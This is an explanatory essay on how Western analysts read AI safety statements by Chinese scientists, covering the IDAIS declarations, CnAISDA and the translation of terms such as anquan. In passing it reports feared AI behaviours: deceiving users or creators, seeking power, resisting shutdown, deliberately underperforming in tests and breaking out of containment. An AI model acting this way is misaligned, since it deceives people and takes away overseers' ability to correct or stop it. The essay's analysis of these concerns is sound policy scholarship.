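# How Western observers interpret AI safety statements by Chinese scientists

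## What do Chinese scientists say about AI risk, and why is its meaning disputed?

Since about 2023, several of China's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) scientists have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control. In October 2023, four of them signed a joint statement with Western colleagues. They warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and said that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

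*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the first public signs of this concern among China's elite scientists to around 2020, before the statement. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who has lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. He and his co-authors argued that the outcome would be catastrophic without countermeasures. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more scientists voiced concern, and they did so more urgently.

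Western observers mostly agree on what the scientists said but disagree about whether it reflects the scientists' own beliefs, the wishes of the Chinese state, or an attempt to gain ground on the United States.

### The speakers

Andrew Yao is probably the most influential of these scientists. He spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and returned to China in 2004. He now heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute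 of AI Safety and Governance. Huang Tiejun is a professor of computer science at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory. Zhou Bowen directs its counterpart, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com.

Those five have technical backgrounds. Xue Lan, whom Western readers cite just as often, is a scholar of public policy. He is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and chairs the expert committee on AI governance that advises China's science ministry. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao's prediction that a capable model will deceive its users is a technical forecast within his own field, while Fu Ying comes to the subject after a career representing the Chinese government.

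English-language coverage often blurs these differences. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng and Xue to a panel on AI risk. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) counted both men as scientists, while Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* described them as officials with links to the science ministry. Neither "scientist" nor "official" fits Xue well, and "official" also fits Zeng poorly.

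### Where they speak

The best-known setting for these statements is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Yao and Zhang started it in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Each meeting has ended in a joint declaration.

| Meeting | Date | What the signatories asked for |
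|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Registration of models above a capability threshold; independent audits; shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks |
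| Venice | September 2024 | International emergency agreements; safety guarantees from developers; money for ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations; global red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; testing before release |

The number of Chinese signatories grew quickly. Xue, Huang and Fu Ying joined in Beijing, as did people from industry, including the chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The scientists took their text to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. The IDAIS organisers' own account is that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but the organisers do not name them.

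The London meeting shifted the focus to criminals and terrorists, who might soon command cyberattack tools that only states had possessed. The signatories wrote mainly about this threat and mentioned loss of control near the end, as a later danger. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the text in both languages on its website in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Among other things, the signatories asked developers to delay the release of dangerous models where tests warrant it. They thought this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Chinese developers increasingly promote such models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, so the request would burden Chinese companies at least as much as American ones.

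Chinese scientists also address international bodies. In July 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". That same month Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that people must keep the ability to press a stop button. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, quotes the two together. The scientist and the diplomat made much the same point, which a listener could take as agreement or as coordination.

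English-language newspapers report many of the other statements. In June 2025, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* quoted Yao as predicting that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and as calling for attention to existential risks.

Chinese-language talks and articles reach the fewest Western readers. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and one of the founders of the field in China, said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control", he said, while the machines were still rudimentary. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him and draws mostly on Chinese sources, many of them speeches given to wholly Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Western readers who know no Chinese depend on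 a translator, who has to decide, for example, whether *anquan* means safety or security.

### Why their independence is uncertain

All of these speakers hold, or have held, posts that tie them to the state. Tsinghua and Peking are state universities, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories have state backing, and Xue's committee advises a ministry. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying also have prominent places in CnAISDA, the association that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prudent people in such positions do not voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that prominent figures occasionally repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled its line, intellectuals have considerable room to comment on their own fields, and what they choose to say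 is some evidence of what they think. Outsiders often cannot tell which situation applies. State ties therefore make these statements harder to believe, but they probably also make them more important. Sheehan points out that senior academics in China fill the government's advisory bodies and have more influence on policy than American academics, who compete with technology executives for attention.

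### Three readings of the same words

Most Western interpretations use one of three readings, or some mixture of them.

- On the **expert-view reading**, a scientist's statement reports what he or she believes about AI risk.
- On the **state-signal reading**, the Chinese state authorised or encouraged the statement, which therefore shows what the state thinks or wants others to know.
- On the **positioning reading**, the statement serves China's advantage, for instance by slowing rivals or winning influence, whatever its author believes.

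A statement can be sincere, officially permitted and diplomatically useful at the same time, so proof of one reading does not refute the others, though people often argue as if it did. Take the claim that AI safety is "a global public good", meaning something that benefits every country and that all should help pay for. Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed it in October 2023. So did Bengio and Russell, whom nobody suspects of speaking for Beijing, which makes it at least plausible that the Chinese signatories meant it too. In July 2024 the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory released a report on the same idea, written with influential policy advisers, at China's main annual AI conference, so the idea was plainly permitted. It is also useful to Chinese diplomacy. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security and strategy at Yao's own university, describes the slogan as a narrative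 that "challenges Western dominance", since it implies that a few nations should not monopolise decisions about AI risk.

The more careful analysts therefore assess each actor separately. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judge that the experts behind CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe, but attribute the government's support for the association mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions. They apply the expert-view reading to the scientists and something closer to the positioning reading to their sponsors.

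### Who is reading, and what depends on it

China specialists such as Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, work from Chinese documents and interviews. AI safety researchers have a different stake in the statements because they want an international agreement on dangerous AI and are looking for people in China who might support one. A few, like Russell, helped write the declarations that others now interpret. MIRI's memo quotes Yao and Zeng alongside President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang, under a title that describes all the quotations as promising signals. This arrangement makes it easy to read the scientists' words as evidence of the state's intentions.

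Observers in Washington usually start from rivalry with China. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. The declarations alone make that view hard to defend. More often, critics accept that the conversation exists but distrust the people in it. Before the Sanders panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised the senator for including Chinese scientists. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party and complained that Sanders was giving China a say in how America handles AI while Beijing locked down its own AI companies. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet each other.

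The two men's remarks were fairly mild, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng argued that current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the technology understands, and Xue called international governance efforts fragmented. The critics had judged the speakers by their affiliations before either spoke. Affiliation is relevant evidence, but it is not enough to establish whether a particular warning is true or sincere.

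Journalists pass these judgements on to the public, and one of them has set out why they matter. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports an argument that he often hears about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

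Thompson notes that people who rely on this reasoning often begin by saying they are not experts on China. But the third step is a claim about China, and the scientists' warnings are part of the public evidence on it. If the warnings are sincere, Americans who favour restraint have counterparts in China, though perhaps not powerful ones. If the state supports the warnings, Beijing may be open to an agreement. Someone who thinks they are meant to slow America down will take them as a reason to go faster.

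Events in September 2026 seemed to support the third step. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for a more moderate pace, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports, and a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering". Chinese state media were reading American warnings as positioning, much as Harrigan had read Chinese ones. Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

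China can refuse an American proposal and still take the danger seriously. In July Xi had called for measures to prevent loss of control, and in September China released a new AI safety framework warning that AI's self-accelerating development could exceed human control. According to CNA, the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can keep under control. Policymakers who hold this view can worry about loss of control and still see no need to slow down. The third step could therefore be true even if the scientists' warnings are sincere and have official backing.

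The second step is also open to dispute, and the scientists hardly address it in their statements. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race although both would be better off if neither did. But he doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive and permanent advantage over the other. If he is right, America would lose less by slowing down alone than the argument assumes.

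## How do the statements reach English-speaking readers, and what does translation change?

Most Americans who argue about these warnings cannot read them in Chinese. They rely on a handful of newsletters, research centres and blogs, whose editors decide which texts to translate, how much of each to print and which English words to use. An editor can quote everyone accurately and still mislead readers about how many Chinese scientists are worried. A few of the most important terms also have no English equivalent with the same range of meaning.

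### The translators and their purposes

Concordia AI has probably done more than any other group to make Chinese scientists' warnings known abroad. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography of its founder, a former investment banker, describes it as a "Beijing-based social enterprise", a label that does not show who funds its work. Concordia published its first survey of Chinese AI safety in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other participants. Its staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), has 107 slides on technical research, regulation, company practice, public opinion and expert views. Another edition came out in July 2026, and the group's newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety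 in China*, was still appearing at the end of October. Concordia also collects translated remarks by Chinese experts on a separate website.

Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng explained their purpose in a podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Tse said that Chinese specialists follow the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's safety research daily, while their foreign counterparts often know very little about work in China. His claim about Chinese specialists is easy to believe. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* traced four Western essays on AI risk, all apparently accessible in mainland China. Discussions of one, "AI 2027", drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

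But Concordia also wanted China to be invited to the summit. British officials were debating this in the summer of 2023, and Concordia argued publicly for including China, as Tse told the Carnegie Council. He added that Concordia had consulted experts and supporters in China to make sure the report matched their understanding. This probably reduced factual errors, but it also gave some of the people in the report a say in how foreigners would see them.

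The newsletter mostly summarises documents and quotes short passages. A typical item gives the background and content, then Concordia's own view under the heading "Implications", which helps readers check the inference. For instance, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The report deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and cascading failures, but Concordia interpreted a few of its measures, such as "system intervention mechanisms", as a hint of concern about loss of control. Readers may find this interpretation generous, but the item gives them enough information to judge it.

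Other projects print longer texts and have less of a stake in AI safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in ChinAI, a newsletter that is free to read and supported by voluntary payments. Readers vote on what he translates next. In 2026 they picked an announcement by CAICT, a think tank with ties to the state, inviting companies to submit their models for testing. ChinAI covered it in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such a vote measures what subscribers are curious about but gives little evidence of what matters most in China.

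Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates whole policy documents. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on AI risk, provided CSET's founding grant in 2019. The centre was still translating in 2026. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from CSET's data project, ETO, lists translations of a draft policy on training data and a plan for AI in schools. Neither subject has much to do with AI escaping control, but such documents help readers judge the warnings because they show what else Chinese officials spend their time on.

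Stanford's DigiChina published the full English text of China's 2017 national AI plan and named the translators. It now also publishes collections of short commentaries by specialists, such as its *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also publishes translations with commentary. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, relies more on interviews and analysis. The China Media Project studies the language of Chinese media and officials, and its researcher Alex Colville has written the most pointed criticism of how Westerners translate "AI safety".

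David Cowhig, a retired American diplomat, runs a translation blog on his own. The pieces he has chosen include a Chinese Marxist critique of AI accelerationism, an item on state security and AI, and another on keeping training data ideologically pure. Cowhig dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as "a distraction" in a September 2026 post, *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig 2026). Most of the analysis that follows is a long answer from ChatGPT, which he labels as such, so quoting it as the judgement of an experienced China specialist would misattribute it.

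MIRI's memo has the most openly political purpose. Joe Rogero wrote it, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). It consists of excerpts, each introduced in about a sentence. MIRI issued versions in April and July 2026 and updated the text again in October.

### Whose words get translated

MIRI describes the memo as a compilation of statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". That purpose excludes Chinese scientists who think loss of control is nonsense or have never thought about it. Five of the thirteen entries in the October version concern experts, and Zeng Yi appears in four of them. The other experts are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's centre for international security. The April version had the same four experts but less official material. Rogero added Xi's speech in July and a government safety framework in October.

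Most of the footnotes cite English-language sources, such as the *South China Morning Post*, Reuters and the Chinese government's own English pages. This favours scientists who address foreigners, either in English or through English-language outlets. MIRI acknowledges that one of Zeng's most vivid remarks, that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants", comes from Concordia's collection. Concordia had chosen the remark from everything Zeng had said before MIRI chose it from that collection.

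Working mainly from English sources also allows small errors. The April and July versions of the memo date CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, the month when Singer, Elmgren and Guest published the article that the memo cites on CnAISDA's leadership. The October version gives the correct month, February. It also makes a more important correction. The July version introduces Xi's words by saying that he "warned that AI could escape human control". The October version drops that paraphrase and keeps the quotation, in which Xi calls for measures "to forestall loss of control". The paraphrase is close to the quotation, but it turns a call for precautions into a prediction.

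The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* corrects part of this bias. Its author looked for people whom Western media had covered less and worked mainly from Chinese sources. But he chose them from among "the most vocal on safety issues", so the essay introduces readers to more worried scientists but cannot show how many there are. One of the three scientists, Zhang Bo, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, and readers who saw only a quotation from him would not know about this commercial interest.

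Concordia selects statements by subject. Ng told the Carnegie Council that she and her colleagues looked for documents, speeches and surveys about the risks of frontier AI. This leaves out experts who worry about jobs or privacy instead, and most of those who never discuss frontier risks. She also acknowledged that the weak data available suggested the Chinese public expects more benefit than harm from AI, while leading experts expressed many more concerns.

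Less worried views do reach English-speaking readers when they come from an institution that publishes reports. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but given it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Ding featured what is probably the same document. Concordia's 2024 report also notes that Chinese industry associations worked mainly on content and data security. Concordia published both findings even though they make it harder to argue that China shares Western fears.

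People who are indifferent to AI safety are much harder to find, since they rarely speak publicly about it. Newsletters also tend to quote the person in charge. When a Chinese standards body set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* quoted the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, who called for anticipating "frontier risks" and was already well known for such views. It listed the four vice-chairs, one of whom works at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but did not include their opinions, which might have told foreign readers something new.

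A collection of quotations can prove that some Chinese scientists hold a view, even if its editor favours cooperation. A few authentic quotations are enough to refute Mahnken's suspicion that there was "no parallel conversation" in China. But even a large collection cannot show that most Chinese scientists agree, because nobody has counted those who said something else or nothing.

Critics of the party-state also give a partial picture when they choose which documents to highlight. Colville and Cowhig pick out genuine documents on ideology and political control, but someone who read nothing else would wrongly conclude that Chinese institutions never discuss AI escaping control.

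One way to avoid this problem is to choose the group before looking for statements. Concordia did roughly this for technical papers. It set out its criteria, published the full list and counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, compared with 6 a month in the seven months before that. Critics can dispute the criteria, which exclude safety research on smaller models, and they can recount the papers. To do the same for opinions, a researcher would have to start with a fixed group, such as the heads of all the major state laboratories, and also record those who said nothing.

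### *Anquan*: safety, security or political control?

Concordia's 2024 report explains that the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security. Concordia uses "safety" to mean protection against accidents and misuse with broadly harmful results, and "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack. It writes "AI safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous, as does Ding in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Readers can at least see from the slash that the translator had a choice to make. But *anquan* (安全) can also mean the stability of the political order, including control over what people read, which neither English word suggests to most people who work on AI.

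Matt Sheehan thinks the balance between these senses has shifted. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that when the Communist Party spoke of *anquan* in AI, it had mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content control. Over the previous year, he said, the Party had begun to use the term in a way that seemed closer to Western usage.

His evidence was the context in which the word appeared. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety in a passage on public security and public safety. Explanatory documents then grouped AI with large industrial accidents. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Sheehan applied the same test to an older slogan. Leaders had long promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the context suggested that they meant national security and Chinese ownership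 of the technology. He was cautious about how far the change went, telling Colville that the two countries' scientific communities "might be talking about the same thing" and that the form of the new supervision system was open to debate.

A year later Colville objected in an article for the China Media Project. He began with a pledge on 人工智能安全 that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, whose English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer had read it as a sign of "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with technical standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, which require developers to guard against 31 risks. Some of these match international practice, but the list opens with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must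 also keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, checks whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Ten of the seventeen companies contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concluded that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of what "safety" means in the pledge. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's good work, while Alibaba's named some and also praised official initiatives. The overlap between AI safety and political control has continued since. The American group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July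 2026 study which found that AI safety frameworks treat departures from party-approved narratives as a security risk.

Colville is right about the standards, and calling them simply "AI safety standards" in English would mislead readers. His inference about the pledge is weaker. Many of the companies that signed it work with the political sense of *anquan* every day, because they must do so to release products in China. But they could still have had dangerous capabilities in mind when they signed the pledge, which is separate from the standards. The chatbots' behavior confirms that censorship is enforced, but Sheehan had himself told Colville that the regulator was constantly testing models and adjusting what counted as unacceptable content. The two men disagree more about how important the newer sense of *anquan* is than about what the word covers.

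The best way to tell what *anquan* means in a text is to look at the dangers the text names. The safety framework of September 2026, as quoted by MIRI, covers reports of models that resist being shut down, deliberately underperform in tests or break out of containment. These dangers are not censorship, however *anquan* is translated.

The ambiguity of *anquan* does not affect most of the scientists' warnings, such as Yao's prediction that models will deceive people and Zhang Bo's remark that "we have already lost control." It matters more when a scientist signs an institutional pledge or heads a body with *anquan* in its name.

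"Control" needs the same care. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower, and she thinks it is best understood as AI systems misbehaving. She noticed that Xi's speech in July 2026 was his first known use of this term for AI specifically. A translator who uses "control" for both terms hides that change. She still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same technical failures as the international AI safety community.

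### Counting the neighbours of *anquan*

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what Sheehan had judged by reading. They collected official AI policy texts from China, the United States and the European Union from 2023 to 2025, and asked which words appear near *anquan* in the Chinese texts and near "safety" in the others. Their program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. It then scored each pair by a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

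NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means that the two appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always do. These are some of the results for *anquan*, which appears in 2,294 windows:

| Neighbouring word | NPMI | Windows with the word | Of these, windows that also contain *anquan* |
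|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |
| Evaluation or testing | 0.226 | 105 | 99 |
| Rights and interests | 0.225 | 75 | 75 |
| Filing (registration with the regulator) | 0.196 | 45 | 44 |
| Society | 0.189 | 562 | 357 |

In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", and in the American texts to "robustness". Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical terms to political aims, and they conclude that it is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". They argue that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so cooperation would be difficult even if they sincerely wanted it. If they are right, a Chinese and an American official could both sign a statement on AI safety without agreeing on much.

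Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. "Stability" appears in fewer than 6 per cent of the windows that contain *anquan*, less often than one would expect of a synonym, and "evaluation" appears almost as often. The samples are also very small. A word that occurs once falls into as many as 15 overlapping windows, so 135 windows correspond to about nine uses of "stability" in the whole Chinese collection. The American result rests on even less evidence, since "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, about as many as a single use would produce.

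The "super-node" description has a similar problem. *Anquan* has more links than any other term in the Chinese network, but "safety" has the same score for links, 0.286, in the European and American networks. The natural test of a bridge is how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, and fifteen Chinese terms score higher than *anquan* on the study's measure of this.

The remaining finding is more modest and agrees with both Sheehan and Colville. In official Chinese texts, *anquan* appears alongside political stability as well as testing, grading and registration. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow, and that their data stop in 2025. The data therefore exclude the framework that mentions shutdown resistance. Guo and Zhang also did not study scientists' speeches, so their results cannot show what Yao or Zeng means by the word.

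### Two names for one association

Leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the AI summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its English and Chinese names do not quite match. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates word for word as "China Artificial Intelligence Development and *Anquan* Research Network".

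The Chinese name puts development first, as does a standing party formula about coordinating "development and security", where official translators normally render *anquan* as "security". A Chinese official would probably recognise the formula at once, but a foreign delegate in Paris would more likely have noticed the resemblance to the British and American AI safety institutes, since "AI Safety" comes directly after "China" in the English name.

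The difference in word order is weak evidence for the positioning reading, that the founders dressed the organisation up for foreigners. Both names contain both words, so English readers see both aims, and organisations everywhere choose foreign names that their audience will understand. Putting development first in Chinese may also have made the project easier to approve at home, even if its founders cared most about safety. We can't tell from the word order of either name which aim the organisation gives more attention.

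To an English speaker, "association" suggests a body with members, officers and perhaps its own budget, while a "research network" can be a looser arrangement among existing institutions. Readers who know only the English name, and who have also heard the body described as China's AI safety institute, may therefore expect it to have more staff and authority than the Chinese name, "research network", suggests. Judging how much it actually has requires information about its resources.

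### Explosion or burst?

"Intelligence explosion" has had a technical meaning in English since 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good used it for a process in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is left far behind. Chinese writers usually translate his phrase as 智能爆炸. The last two characters, *baozha*, are the ordinary word for the explosion of a bomb.

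Some texts have 智能爆发 instead, including an article in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. *Baofa* is used for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of war or disease, and the sudden takeoff of an industry. So 智能爆发 may be another translation of Good's term, or it may mean only a burst of intelligence, in which AI improves very fast. If the *Qiushi* article uses the term in the first sense, a central idea of Western AI safety has reached an authoritative party source. The second sense would make it a much more ordinary remark, one that either an AI enthusiast or a pessimist could make.

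The two terms differ by a single character, which isn't enough to determine the translation, so a translator should look for the mechanism the author describes. English versions of Gao Wen's 2021 paper use "intelligence explosion", and the stronger term fits because he and his co-authors describe machines that keep improving themselves. The September 2026 framework explicitly uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for this mechanism. Where an author writes only that a *baofa* is coming, "burst" is the safer translation, with the Chinese in brackets.

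The same caution applies to "consciousness", a word that can make Chinese scientists sound more confused than they are. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). A Western researcher may take this as a claim that machines will have feelings, and stop reading. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang more likely meant a combination of lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan, which together would let a system act independently, a worry already familiar in the West. It also criticises the 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence that Huang Tiejun co-wrote, in which "consciousness" seems to mean a useful way of learning in one passage and the source of dangerous disobedience in another. A translator who chose an English term to suit each passage would make the argument clearer than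 it is in the original.

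## How do analysts judge what a Chinese statement is worth as evidence?

An accurate translation establishes what a Chinese scientist said, but an analyst still has to decide what the statement is evidence of. The usual methods come from the study of Chinese politics and military affairs, where the people being studied explain very little. In an example from a ChinaFile article, a researcher who wants to know one leader's view on reforming state-owned companies can't interview him or read transcripts of his meetings, so she must rely on scripted speeches and the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. AI scientists are easier to study because they publish papers and answer questions at conferences. Some of the methods therefore work better on them than on politicians, while others hardly work at all.

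### Who wrote it, and where did it appear?

Many China specialists start by ranking the source. Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, sorts Chinese texts into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. Her ranking appeared in a footnote to a paper by Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, and The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) later helped to popularise it as a visual guide. A text is authoritative if specialists recognise its author or outlet as expressing the leadership's position, as with leaders' speeches and foreign ministry statements. Quasi-authoritative texts include newspaper commentaries under invented bylines, a practice that 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* highlights. Most work that scholars publish under their own names is non-authoritative, meaning that the censors permit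 it but the leadership has not endorsed it.

The ranking helps foreigners avoid treating everything from a state-run outlet as official policy. They usually make this mistake with the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters quote so often that one critic ran a Twitter campaign asking people to ignore it.

The ranking separates statements about AI that foreign readers often see side by side. Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to forestall loss of control counts as authoritative, while Andrew Yao's prediction that models will deceive people does not, although Yao knows far more about the subject. To learn the leadership's position from MIRI's memo, a reader would have to set aside most of the scientists' remarks.

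However, Miller and Swaine were studying China's policy towards the United States, and 88 Bar cautions that their lists are far from complete. Some cases in AI policy are hard to classify. Xue Lan chairs a committee that advises a ministry, but he does not run the ministry. The party journal *Qiushi* is an authoritative outlet, whatever the standing of the person writing in it.

A high-ranking document can also be unclear. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* cites Xi's report to the 2017 party congress, one of the highest-ranking documents, which promised "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. The phrase could mean modern equipment, the ability to defeat the United States in a regional war, or global reach. Foreigners cannot tell which, and party leaders may not have decided.

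Lower-ranked sources are sometimes more useful. The same essay points out that Chinese academics can offer insight into questions the party has not settled or is reconsidering, and loss of control was probably such a question for most of the period since 2023. But the essay warns that foreigners struggle to tell well-informed experts from those who simply write a lot.

### The same speaker at home and abroad

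In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) advise analysts to read outlets meant for foreigners alongside those meant for Chinese audiences. Someone who wants only to influence foreigners has little reason to repeat the message at home. On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider made a related point about China's military, which he said "does have to talk to itself". Officers cannot work together from a version of their plans written to mislead outsiders.

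On national security, Scobell and He think the two sets of messages are largely consistent. They draw on a May 2025 white paper that describes the party's own rule as the most fundamental thing to maintain. The government published the paper openly, though that sentence seems unlikely to appeal to foreign readers.

To apply the method to a scientist, an analyst compares what the scientist has told Chinese and foreign audiences about the same subject and looks for claims made to only one of them. Zeng Yi's warning to the UN Security Council and his comparison of humans to ants, in Concordia's collection, express much the same fear, which is some evidence that he does not tailor his message for foreigners.

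Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND Corporation report, distinguishes the party's internal channels (*neibu*) from its public ones (*gongkai*). Party leaders argue in the internal channels and publish a policy once they at least appear to agree. A scientist's talk at a conference in Wuzhen is public in this sense, even if it is given in Chinese. Officials, research funders and any foreigner with translation software can follow it.

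People also have reasons to be insincere at home. Chinese officials repeat the leadership's phrases word for word to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. A scientist might do something similar, or warn about AI to attract research money. A warning to a Chinese audience is therefore evidence that the speaker isn't performing for foreigners, but weaker evidence that the warning is sincere.

### Following a phrase

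Party leaders announce policy in set phrases called *tifa* (提法), which analysts can track through successive documents. Wang describes how to recognise one. Officials and party media repeat it verbatim, because leaders claim that any rewording would change the underlying assessment. It has a clear line of authority to a leader or leading body, and it appears in documents that party organs receive. Many *tifa* also combine two competing aims. An analyst records when a phrase first appeared, who used it and where, and then looks for changes. Officials who fail to repeat a phrase that leaders have announced may disagree with the policy.

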